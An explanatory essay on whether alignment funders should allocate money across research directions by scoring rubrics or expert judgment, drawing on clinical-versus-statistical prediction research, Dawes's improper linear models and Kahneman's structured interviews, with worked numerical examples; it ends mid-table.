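# Scoring Rubrics or Expert Judgment for Choosing Alignment Research Directions

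## The decision and the two ways of making it

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The field divides into research directions, also called agendas, each broad enough to include many projects. Some researchers study the inner workings of trained models, some design ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, and some try to prove theorems about what training can guarantee. Money, computing power and experienced staff are scarce, so somebody has to decide how much each direction gets, usually years before anyone can tell whether it has reduced risk.

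A funder can decide in two basic ways, with a scoring rubric or by holistic judgment. A scoring rubric is a fixed list of criteria, each with a scale, and a stated rule for combining the scores. In holistic judgment, an expert weighs everything at once and gives an overall verdict, with no stated rule for combining the considerations. Many real procedures use elements of both.

### Who decides, and how much money is at stake

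Private foundations supply most of the grant money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small online grantmaking platform, lists thirteen funders and the amount each will probably give in 2026. The amounts add up to about $1.85 billion, but this total is rough because many of the figures are best guesses, some money appears twice where one funder gives through another, and the list covers policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research. More than half comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to commit over $1 billion.

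Governments run open competitions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched one, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 winners from more than 800 applications, with a total of £27 million available. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million each. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, according to Manifund.

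Inside AI companies, research leads choose how to use limited staff time and computing power. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's own estimate for a single week. A lead's choice can change a whole team's direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully and towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

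These people have little record of past outcomes to consult. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said it was putting $7.5 million into the Alignment Project partly because "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

### A funder with $10 million

Suppose a funder has $10 million and three directions to compare.

Interpretability of model internals is the study of what a neural network's internal activity represents. Researchers might, for instance, try to work out whether a model is pursuing an aim that never appears in its written answers.

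In oversight by debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope the judge can recognise a flaw once the opposing system points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone. If so, people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Researchers working on theoretical guarantees try to prove that a training procedure, given enough data and training time, will produce a model with a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. They have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, where the proofs are most wanted.

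A funder with a rubric would first choose the criteria. Three are standard among the foundations that fund this work: importance (how much success would matter), tractability (how much progress extra money buys), and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for junior grantmakers placed through a research training programme, lists write-ups on these three criteria and interviews with outside experts among the duties.

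The three belong together for an arithmetical reason. What a funder wants to know is how much good an extra dollar does, and that quantity factors into three parts:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollars)

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per dollar. Neglectedness depends only on what others already spend. An extra $10 million doubles the funding of a field that runs on $10 million a year, but it is a 5% increase for a field that runs on $200 million. To make up for that difference, the product of importance and tractability would have to be twenty times as high for the better-funded direction.

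Few funders can fill in those quantities, so they use ratings from 1 to 5 as a stand-in. The scores below are invented.

| Direction | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| Debate | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 36 |
| Theoretical guarantees | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |

Theoretical guarantees rank first if the funder adds the scores, but last if the funder multiplies them, because their score of 1 for tractability keeps the product low. Debate ranks first under multiplication. The ratings are the same in both columns. The factoring above supports multiplying, but less strongly than it seems to, since a rating of 4 need not mean twice as much as a rating of 2. A rubric therefore still relies on judgment, but some of that judgment happens earlier, when the funder picks the criteria, the scales and the rule, and everyone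 can see those choices.

A senior researcher would instead work without a grid, or at least without a total. The researcher would read the plans, talk to the people behind them and ask whatever seemed to matter: whether the interpretability group has a method that still works on the largest models, whether the theorists have a problem they can actually solve, who else would hire these people if the grant fell through. Some of the questions would involve more than one direction. For example, a debate procedure might be safe if both systems learn to argue in the intended way but useless if ordinary training never teaches them to, and the theorists study whether it does. The debate grant may therefore be worth more if the funder also pays for theory, which a rubric that scores each direction separately can't record. A researcher who noticed this might put $6 million into debate and $4 million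 into theory, and could defend the split in conversation without being able to derive it.

Lindsey argued for the change at Anthropic this way, citing developments in the field: newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and the company increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour after the fact.

Researchers call the skill behind such choices research taste. *Research Taste* (Arnold and patrickdward, 2025) defines it as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". It applies to small decisions, such as which experiment to run next, and to large ones, such as which agenda deserves five years of work. People develop taste by making choices and seeing how they turn out, which takes days for an experiment but can take most of a career for an agenda. A researcher with excellent taste in experiments may therefore have had very little practice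 at the choice the funder is asking about.

### Collecting information and combining it

Choosing a direction involves collecting information about the options and then combining it into a decision. People who argue about rubrics often treat these two steps as one, but expert judgment can be used in either, both, or neither.

No instrument measures the tractability of debate, so a funder has to ask people who have worked on the method. Their answers are judgments, even when expressed as precise numbers, but the funder can combine them with a fixed formula. This is mechanical combination, in which the same inputs always give the same output, whoever runs the calculation. A funder could also do the reverse by gathering only counts (papers published, researchers employed, dollars already committed) and asking a senior researcher for a verdict based on them. In that case, the collecting is mechanical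 and the combining is holistic.

Experts can supply scores while a formula ranks the options, as in *Expert Survey* (2025). Specialists rated areas of AI safety research for importance and tractability on a five-point scale, and the survey's organisers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score". For example, work on evaluating deception, scheming and similar behaviour averaged 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, so it scored 20.19.

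The Alignment Project, by contrast, gave reviewers a shared checklist but left people to decide how to combine the criteria. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for first-stage proposals: whether the work is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Shortlisted teams then wrote full applications, which went to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and each funder in the coalition could score by its own criteria. *How to apply* contains no weights or formula.

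These five criteria also fit a proposal, meaning a plan for one project, better than they fit a direction. A debate project could be relevant, feasible, new, practical and well staffed, and still belong to a direction that never produces useful results.

A funder who uses a rubric still needs people who understand the subject to supply nearly every number in it. Once scoring and combining are treated as separate steps, the common complaint that rubrics replace these people with arithmetic is much weaker. The remaining dispute is whether they should also combine the numbers. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl began comparing formulas with expert judgments and found that the formulas usually did at least as well.

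### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent assessments of the same thing agree. Validity is how well assessments track the outcome they are meant to predict. A funder needs only a second judge to measure reliability, but it needs an outcome measure, a later result to check the prediction against, to measure validity, and alignment funders seldom have one.

Agreement between judges can be measured, and it is easy to mistake it for accuracy, which is what matters. Suppose four senior researchers independently rate the three directions, and all give interpretability a 5, debate a 3 and theoretical guarantees a 2. Their ratings are perfectly reliable. Now suppose that ten years later a theorem has led developers to abandon a dangerous training method, debate has helped a little, and interpretability tools have never caught anything that mattered. The judges'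 ranking would then be the exact reverse of how useful the directions turned out to be.

This can happen without any carelessness. The four judges may have trained in the same places, read the same papers and seen the same early results impress everyone. Averaging over more judges cancels errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share, so adding a fifth judge with the same background would only have made the panel more confident.

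Disagreement, however, does limit how valid the scores can be. If two judges give the same direction a 5 and a 1, at least one of them is far off. In the standard statistical model of test scores, the correlation between a score and the outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. (A correlation of 1 means perfect tracking and 0 means none.) If single judges' scores correlate with one another at 0.25, one judge's score can correlate with the outcome at no more than 0.5. Adding judges raises that limit, because the average of several scores is more reliable than a single score. But more agreement among the judges doesn't show how close the panel comes to the limit.

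In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can choose between alignment proposals. They had no list of proposals known to have succeeded or failed, so they scored the models by agreement with experienced human researchers, and acknowledged that they were using human judgment as a proxy for the truth. A perfect score would show only that a model chooses as those researchers do.

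### Three positions

Defenders of the rubric want the funder to set the criteria and the rule for combining scores in advance, ask experts for the scores, and fund the direction that scores highest. Their best reason is consistency, because a formula gives tractability the same weight every time, and a persuasive advocate for theory cannot change that weight after seeing the totals.

Defenders of holistic judgment would find the researchers with the best taste and let them decide. A list of criteria may leave out what matters most about a direction because nobody thought to include it, such as the way debate depends on results in learning theory. Two leading interpretability teams changed course within about a year, so a list can also go out of date before the grants awarded under it have ended.

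In structured judgment, experts score separate criteria before giving an overall verdict. They would rate all three directions for importance, then all three for tractability, and so on. Only then would they say where the $10 million should go, and they could depart from the totals. The best reason for this order is that liking an idea in general tends to influence every opinion about its parts, so it helps to record those opinions before asking for a verdict. The final verdict still lets experts account for anything the criteria missed.

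## Clinical versus statistical prediction

Most of the evidence for letting a formula combine the numbers comes from research on patients, prisoners and students. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, defined its main terms in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl used "clinical prediction" to mean a specialist's holistic judgment about a case, and "statistical (or actuarial) prediction" to mean combining data mechanically, with a formula or table based on how past cases turned out.

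Meehl asked whether clinical or statistical prediction is more accurate when both use the same information. People often argued instead about the information itself, such as whether a personality test is more informative than an interview. A fair comparison keeps the information the same and changes only the way of combining it.

In practice the judges usually had more information than the formula used. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a study of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their grades by putting two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation fitted to earlier students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same students' grades using those two numbers plus several more tests, an eight-page form about each student's life,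 and an interview. For women, the equation's predictions correlated 0.70 with actual grades and the counsellors' correlated 0.69. For men, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35.

The oldest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about offenders on parole in Illinois, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many were favourable. Predictions of success on parole based on this count were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also skip some of the hard cases by marking them as doubtful.

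Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or more accurate. Meehl did not yet think this justified a general law. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis.

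### The 2000 meta-analysis

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies that had accumulated since and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. An earlier summary, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), describes the pool in more detail. The studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, treatment outcomes, job and training performance, violence, parole violations and business bankruptcy. The judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to medical specialists.

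Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win for formulas or judges only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas won 64 studies, judges won 8, and 64 were ties. In other analyses of the same studies, formulas won between 33% and 47% of studies and judges won between 6% and 16%. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a second meta-analysis, from 2006, with similar results. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favoured clinicians.

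Formulas and experts did about equally well roughly half the time, so the common summary that formulas beat experts is too strong. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favor of the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply an equation. An alignment funder would save much less because it would still need experts to supply the scores.

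Some details of the studies count against holistic judgment more than the averages do. In every study the judges had all the information the formula had, and in most they had more. Experience and training made little difference to how well judges did against the formula, so a funder may not solve the problem by finding someone more senior. Judges did relatively worse when the information included an interview. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had no field or type of judge in common. They attributed those results to chance and to the judges' extra information.

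### Hiring and admissions

Hiring and admissions are closer to grantmaking than medical diagnosis is. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas used the same kinds of information about workers or students. The experts knew the jobs and organisations involved. The figures below are average correlations between the predictions and the later outcome.

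| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

People quote the result in the first row, where the formula predicts job performance more than 50% better than the experts do. The two formula columns differ because weights chosen to fit one group of people partly fit chance patterns in that group, so the formula does worse on the next group. The strictest estimate allows for this, which reduces the advantage for job performance to about 43% and removes it for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades.

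The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. The training row is based on 188 people. In one of the nine job-performance samples, the formula's figure and the experts' figure came from two different meta-analyses, and Kuncel and colleagues could not determine how much of the same information the experts had seen. However, the studies cover only people's measured results, and errors in measuring job performance hide some of the formulas' advantage. The evidence suggests that formulas are clearly better at predicting job performance and grades, but perhaps no better at predicting who gets promoted.

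### Why judges lose accuracy

Judges weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. An interviewer may give one candidate's past achievements a lot of weight and barely notice an equal record in the next file. A formula applies the same weights to every candidate, though those weights may be bad.

The cost of inconsistency is easy to work out. Suppose a senior researcher has a sound policy for rating proposals. If the researcher could apply it identically every time, the ratings would correlate 0.5 with how useful the projects turn out to be. But when the researcher rates the same proposals again a month later, having forgotten the first scores, the two sets correlate only 0.6. That is the reliability of the ratings. About 60% of their variation comes from the policy and 40% from whatever differed on the day. The ratings therefore correlate √0.6, or about 0.77, with the researcher's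 own policy, and if the day's accidents have nothing to do with usefulness, they correlate with usefulness at

0.5 × √0.6 ≈ 0.39

A formula that captured the policy would have the full correlation of 0.5. If ratings and usefulness both follow bell curves, choosing the higher-rated of two random proposals picks the better one about 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and about 63% of the time at 0.39, a difference of about four choices in every hundred.

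Consistency is only part of the story. Kuncel and colleagues use a scheme called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in the 1950s. If the judge adds nothing beyond a weighted sum of the facts, then

judge's accuracy = (how well the facts can predict the outcome) × (how closely the judge's weights match the best ones) × (how consistently the judge applies them)

where each term is a correlation. In the example, the first two terms multiply to 0.5 and the third is 0.77. For inconsistency alone to explain the drop from 0.44 to 0.28 in job performance, the experts' reliability would have to be as low as 0.4, so poor weights probably explain some of it. Judges could still make up the loss through insights that no weighted sum contains. Research that Kuncel and colleagues cite usually puts the value of such insights at zero or close to it.

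A funder can also reduce inconsistency without a formula by asking more people. If four researchers shared the policy in the example and their errors were independent, their average rating would have a reliability of about 0.86 and would correlate 0.46 with usefulness, which would remove most of the formula's advantage. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that averaging across several raters is the most promising improvement for organisations that refuse to give up expert judgment. This matters for the choice between rubric and expert because many of the studies compare a formula with individual judges, while a funder can usually afford a panel.

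### Weights without outcome data

The formulas in many of these studies took their weights from past outcomes, which an alignment funder doesn't have. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that formulas keep much of their advantage over expert judgment without this data. Dawes calls a weighted sum a proper linear model if its weights are chosen to best fit known outcomes. In an improper linear model, the weights are set some other way, such as by making them all equal, using someone's intuition, or drawing them at random.

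The weights may also come from the judge. A researcher collects an expert's past verdicts, finds the weights that best reproduce them, and then uses those weights in place of the expert. Fitting this model of the judge requires no outcome data. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested the method with 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. For 26 of the 29, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on.

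Dawes compared several kinds of weights on the same data. Each figure is a correlation with the true outcome, and the last column is for weights that researchers fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
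| Graduate grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the random column, Dawes drew the size of each weight at random and fixed only its sign, so that better test scores, say, always counted in an applicant's favour. Surprisingly, these weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and sometimes better. This weakens the explanation of Goldberg's result that experts have a sound policy but apply it inconsistently. In these data, the experts knew which facts to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but their sense of how much each fact should count added little.

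Exact weights matter so little because sums of the same facts tend to agree. If X and Y are unrelated, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80, although each gives double weight to a different fact. Adding also helps in itself. Take three criteria that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another. Their equally weighted sum correlates with the outcome at

(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) ÷ √(3 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.44

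which is well above any of the three alone. Fitted weights can improve on this, but only with enough past cases. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 for each criterion, so a funder with three criteria would need 45 to 60 research directions whose results it already knew. In the table, fitted weights were clearly better only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were 861 patients.

The evidence for equal weights also has limits. The Illinois and Oregon judges were predicting grades for the same 90 students, so the table's four rows cover only three sets of cases. Across their 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas. This may be partly because the scores were raw. Dawes insists on standardising every criterion first, which means rescaling the scores so that each criterion has the same average and spread. Otherwise the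 criterion with the widest spread dominates the total. If reviewers give every alignment direction a 4 or a 5 for importance but use the whole scale for neglectedness, neglectedness will largely decide the ranking, even if the funder didn't intend it to.

The result that weights hardly matter may not apply to alignment rubrics. It holds when the criteria rise together or are unrelated, but fails when one tends to fall as another rises. Tractability and neglectedness may well be related in this way, since people crowd into work on which they can make progress. The invented scores for the $10 million decision had this pattern: interpretability had 4 for tractability and 2 for neglectedness, debate had 3 and 3, and theoretical guarantees had 1 and 5. If the funder doubles the weight on tractability, the totals are 14 for interpretability, 13 for debate and 12 for theory. Doubling the weight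 on neglectedness instead reverses the order, with totals of 12, 13 and 16.

Dawes's best example of a decision without outcome data involves the same kind of conflict. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, but civil liberties groups objected that the proposed one would cause worse injuries. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what they cared about, and they named stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion, without saying which bullet they preferred. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The top-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it.

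All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm. Any sensible weighting of the two would have picked one of those eight, so the scoring removed the plainly inferior options and left a choice that depended on values. A rubric for alignment research might do the same, if experts can rate research directions such as debate or interpretability as reliably as they can rate bullets.

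### From parolees to research directions

Recht argues that when a test measures average accuracy over many cases with a short list of possible outcomes, as Meehl's does, its rules more or less determine that formulas will win. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on every recorded fact, and 30 of them will succeed. If the forecaster's penalty is the average squared error, the best possible forecast is 30% for everyone, with a penalty of 0.21. A judge who gives half of them a 50% chance and the other half 10%, on hunches unrelated to the results, gets a penalty of 0.25. The judge could beat the 30% forecast only by knowing something missing from the record, but Meehl's comparison gives both sides the same information.

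This argument covers formulas that draw on past success rates, and nobody has such rates for alignment research. A scoring rubric for research directions is mechanical, but no record of earlier successes stands behind it. Grove and Meehl warn against confusing the two. The case for a rubric therefore has to rest on Dawes's results, and it needs four premises:

1. The funder makes many choices among comparable cases, so that better accuracy on average is worth having.
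2. The criteria are valid, at least to the extent that a higher score on each goes with a better result.
3. There is an outcome to predict, and formulas would outperform judges on it as they have on outcomes that researchers could measure.
4. The environment is stable enough for criteria chosen today to remain useful until the work is done.

If all four hold, the funder should ask experts for the scores and let a fixed rule combine them.

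#### Comparable cases

A senior researcher may object that parole decisions involve many similar cases, but a research direction such as interpretability has few close parallels. Grove and Meehl use an example to answer the general objection that each case is unique. A prisoner must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. Any sane prisoner would take the odds into account, even though there will be only one shot.

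The reply is right about odds, but a revolver's odds can be found by counting its rounds. To estimate the odds for oversight by debate, a funder must first choose a comparison group. Debate could be grouped with schemes for supervising AI, with adversarial procedures such as trials, or with ideas that looked good in theory before being tried at scale. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that this choice is a real difficulty because each group gives a different probability. The groups for research directions are also tiny.

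The assumption that a small improvement in accuracy matters is much safer for proposals than for research directions. UK AISI had more than 800 applications to judge in one competition, so four better choices per hundred would mean more than 30 better choices overall. A funder dividing $10 million among three directions makes only a few choices, and the same improvement would be almost impossible to distinguish from luck.

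#### Valid criteria

When the Minnesota clerk used high-school rank to predict university grades, data from earlier students had already shown that rank was a useful predictor. By contrast, no one has checked whether alignment research directions that experts rate as more important or tractable later reduce risk more than those they rate lower.

Dawes argues that experts are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival. Even impressionistic ratings can work as inputs to a formula. A 1941 scale for predicting which schizophrenic patients would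 benefit from electroshock therapy included psychiatrists' opinions on whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and its designer set the weights by judgment. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists' own forecasts identified 52%.

That is encouraging for a rubric made of opinions, but medicine had a long record linking what doctors see in patients to what happens to them. Alignment researchers have few finished cases to show which features of a direction matter. It may even be unclear whether a criterion should count for or against a direction. Neglectedness normally counts in favour, but it may count against a direction that has little funding because the people who looked at it closely gave up. A formula applies its criteria consistently, so if it counts one the wrong way, it will repeat the mistake in every case.

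#### A measurable outcome

Every study in the meta-analyses had an outcome measure. Dawes discusses what to do when the outcome that matters can't be measured, using the example of a committee that selects graduate students for how their careers will turn out 20 years later. If the committee still has a good idea of which qualities help, Dawes says, it should add up scores for those qualities, since the alternative is for the same people to combine them by intuition.

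Critics said the results might be different for important, long-range outcomes. Dawes called this an argument from a vacuum. The distant future is harder to predict for everyone, and judges are already less accurate than formulas, so they would become more accurate only if formulas lost accuracy much faster with time. Dawes saw no reason to expect that, and noted that the critics had had 25 years to produce a counterexample.

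The first half of this reply is reasonable, but the second is weaker than it sounds. If nobody can measure an outcome, nobody can show whether judges or formulas predict it better, so the lack of examples gives a funder no reason to favor either. The reasoning about mechanism does carry over to alignment research. Experts rating directions will presumably be inconsistent, as experts are elsewhere, and a fixed rule would remove that inconsistency from the final step. How much accuracy this would add depends on how accurate the scores were to begin with, which can't be determined from the psychology of prediction.

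#### A stable environment

Formulas go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly refit their prediction systems for this reason, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years.

Kuncel and colleagues are not worried by the same objection in hiring. They say that the main components of a manager's job have hardly changed since the 1950s, and that a formula still works despite fairly large shifts in the importance of its criteria. It fails badly only if something that used to help performance begins to hurt it, which they had never seen reported. If that did happen, experts could set new weights and still use the formula to combine the scores.

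Alignment research offers less protection against outdated criteria. A rubric from two years ago might have given extra points to methods that read a model's written reasoning, but the shift towards unwritten reasoning that Lindsey described would make those points worth less now. Neglectedness can change with a single large grant. Experts' habits also go out of date, as Grove and Meehl point out about clinicians, and neither method can handle a new development that resembles nothing in the past. Still, a researcher who reads the news may adjust in a week, while a rubric doesn't change until somebody rewrites it. Kuncel and colleagues' suggestion to revise the scores and weights often, but between funding rounds and for all directions at once, suits this field well.

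### Broken legs

Meehl's broken-leg example, which psychologists still use, is the best-known objection to following a formula. In Grove and Meehl's telling, an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then a researcher learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would now ignore the 84%, because the equation has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to be worth including.

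Each rare fact of this kind is unusual, but there are many different ones, so together they could affect a good share of cases. If experts can spot them, they should overrule the formula. Grove and Meehl reply that the expert and the formula have the same success rate wherever they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that experts aren't more accurate, so their departures from the formula must usually be mistakes.

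Grove and Meehl themselves see a gap in this reply. Experts sometimes depart from the formula because they have noticed a broken leg, and sometimes only because they weigh ordinary facts inconsistently. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert reverses its answer in 20 of them. Four of the 20 involve a broken leg, and the expert is right in all four. In the other 16, the expert is right four times and the formula 12. The expert ends up with 66 correct answers, four fewer than the formula. Reversing the formula only in the four broken-leg cases would have produced 74.

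So the total can hide valuable departures from the formula among careless ones. Grove and Meehl tentatively advise allowing departures but setting a high threshold for them, though they knew of no study that had tested this. An older result suggests that unrestricted departures do harm. In one study that Meehl reviewed, student counsellors who could see the formula's forecast of a student's grades before making their own were somewhat less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

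A broken leg differs from an ordinary hunch because anyone can verify it by looking at the cast, and everyone agrees on what it implies. A few facts about research come close to that standard, for example that the only person who can carry out the project has taken another job, that another group has already published the result, or that a mathematician has proved the proposed guarantee impossible. A reviewer's feeling that a direction is "about to take off" doesn't qualify, and neither does an untested suspicion that a method won't work on larger models.

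The link between debate and learning theory is harder to classify, because researchers could reasonably dispute how strong it is. A funder could handle it without an override by adding the combination of the two to the list as a fourth option and having the experts score it with the rest. This would also fit Meehl's view of what experts are for, because deciding which research directions belong on the list is an open-ended question. According to Recht, Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for such questions and reserved the formula for questions with a short list of possible answers.

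Kuncel and colleagues recommend writing down the reason for each remaining override, so that someone can later count how often the overrides helped. An alignment funder could start this record with its next grant, but it might have nothing to count for many years.

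## Scoring first and judging last: from army interviews to investment decisions

In 1955, a year after Meehl's book came out, the Israeli army told Daniel Kahneman, a 21-year-old lieutenant, to redesign its interviews for combat recruits. Kahneman, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, had a bachelor's degree in psychology and had just read Meehl. His new interview combined a rubric with intuition, and more than sixty years later he helped turn it into a procedure for business decisions.

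### The army interview

Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that under the old system, young draftees with a few weeks' training talked to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and formed a general impression of how well he would do. The army had already compared these impressions with recruits' later performance and found them almost useless as predictions.

Kahneman kept the interview short but now had interviewers cover six traits in a fixed order, including responsibility, sociability and "masculine pride". For each trait, they asked factual questions about the recruit's earlier life, such as how many jobs he had held and how often he saw friends, and scored it from 1 to 5 before moving to the next. A formula would then combine the scores. Kahneman told the interviewers to concentrate on being reliable and "leave the predictive validity to me".

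The interviewers nearly mutinied, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots!" So Kahneman let them end each interview by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving one overall score from 1 to 5.

A few months and several hundred interviews later, commanding officers evaluated the soldiers. The sum of the six scores predicted these evaluations much better than the old impressions had, though Kahneman calls the sum only "moderately useful". Surprisingly, the closed-eyes rating did just as well. Kahneman gave the two equal weight in the final formula.

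A late rating like this improves the prediction only if it differs somewhat from the scores. If two predictors each correlate r with the outcome and c with each other, their average correlates with the outcome at

r × √(2 ÷ (1 + c))

If two ratings each correlate 0.3 with the outcome, their average correlates 0.35 with it when the ratings correlate 0.5 with each other, but only 0.31 when they correlate 0.9. According to Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, the scores and the closed-eyes rating together predicted performance best. The interviewers had presumably noticed something the six trait scores didn't capture, or at least made different mistakes in the closed-eyes rating than in the scores.

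Kahneman's account gives no correlations and doesn't establish why the closed-eyes rating was so much better than the old impressions. The new interviewers gave their verdict later, but they also had better information because they had spent the interview asking about facts. No group collected the same facts but gave its verdict first, so nobody can tell how much the delay itself contributed.

### The halo effect

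Kahneman fixed the order of the traits to limit the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every score. An interviewer who likes a recruit in the first minute will probably rate the recruit's punctuality more generously too. In *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, a podcast conversation with the author Annie Duke, Kahneman says that interviewers form an intuition very quickly and spend the rest of the interview justifying it, so they learn very little more.

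A halo makes a rubric less accurate by making its scores repeat one another. In the earlier example, adding three criteria raised the correlation with the outcome from 0.3 to 0.44, because the criteria correlated only 0.2 with one another. Suppose a halo raises that 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves each criterion as accurate as before. The sum then correlates with the outcome at

(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) ÷ √(3 + 6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32

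which is hardly better than a single criterion. The funder has three columns of numbers but little more than one opinion.

Delaying the verdict should help because a scorer who hasn't reached a conclusion has nothing to defend yet. Kahneman told Duke that people often know what conclusion they want and then find reasons that fit it, so writing down scores is no use if the scorer has already decided.

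A reviewer who has read a whole proposal, or has known its author for ten years, will have a view of it before scoring anything, and delaying the overall judgment can't remove that view. Giving different criteria to different people protects against this better than reordering the questions on a form, because someone who checks only the staffing plan may never learn how exciting the theory is.

### Structured and unstructured interviews

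In a structured interview, the interviewer asks planned questions and scores the answers on set scales. An unstructured interview is a conversation that ends in an overall impression. Personnel psychologists have measured how both correlate with later job performance in many studies, and for years they relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the correlations in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022).

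| Interview | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Value that about one setting in ten falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

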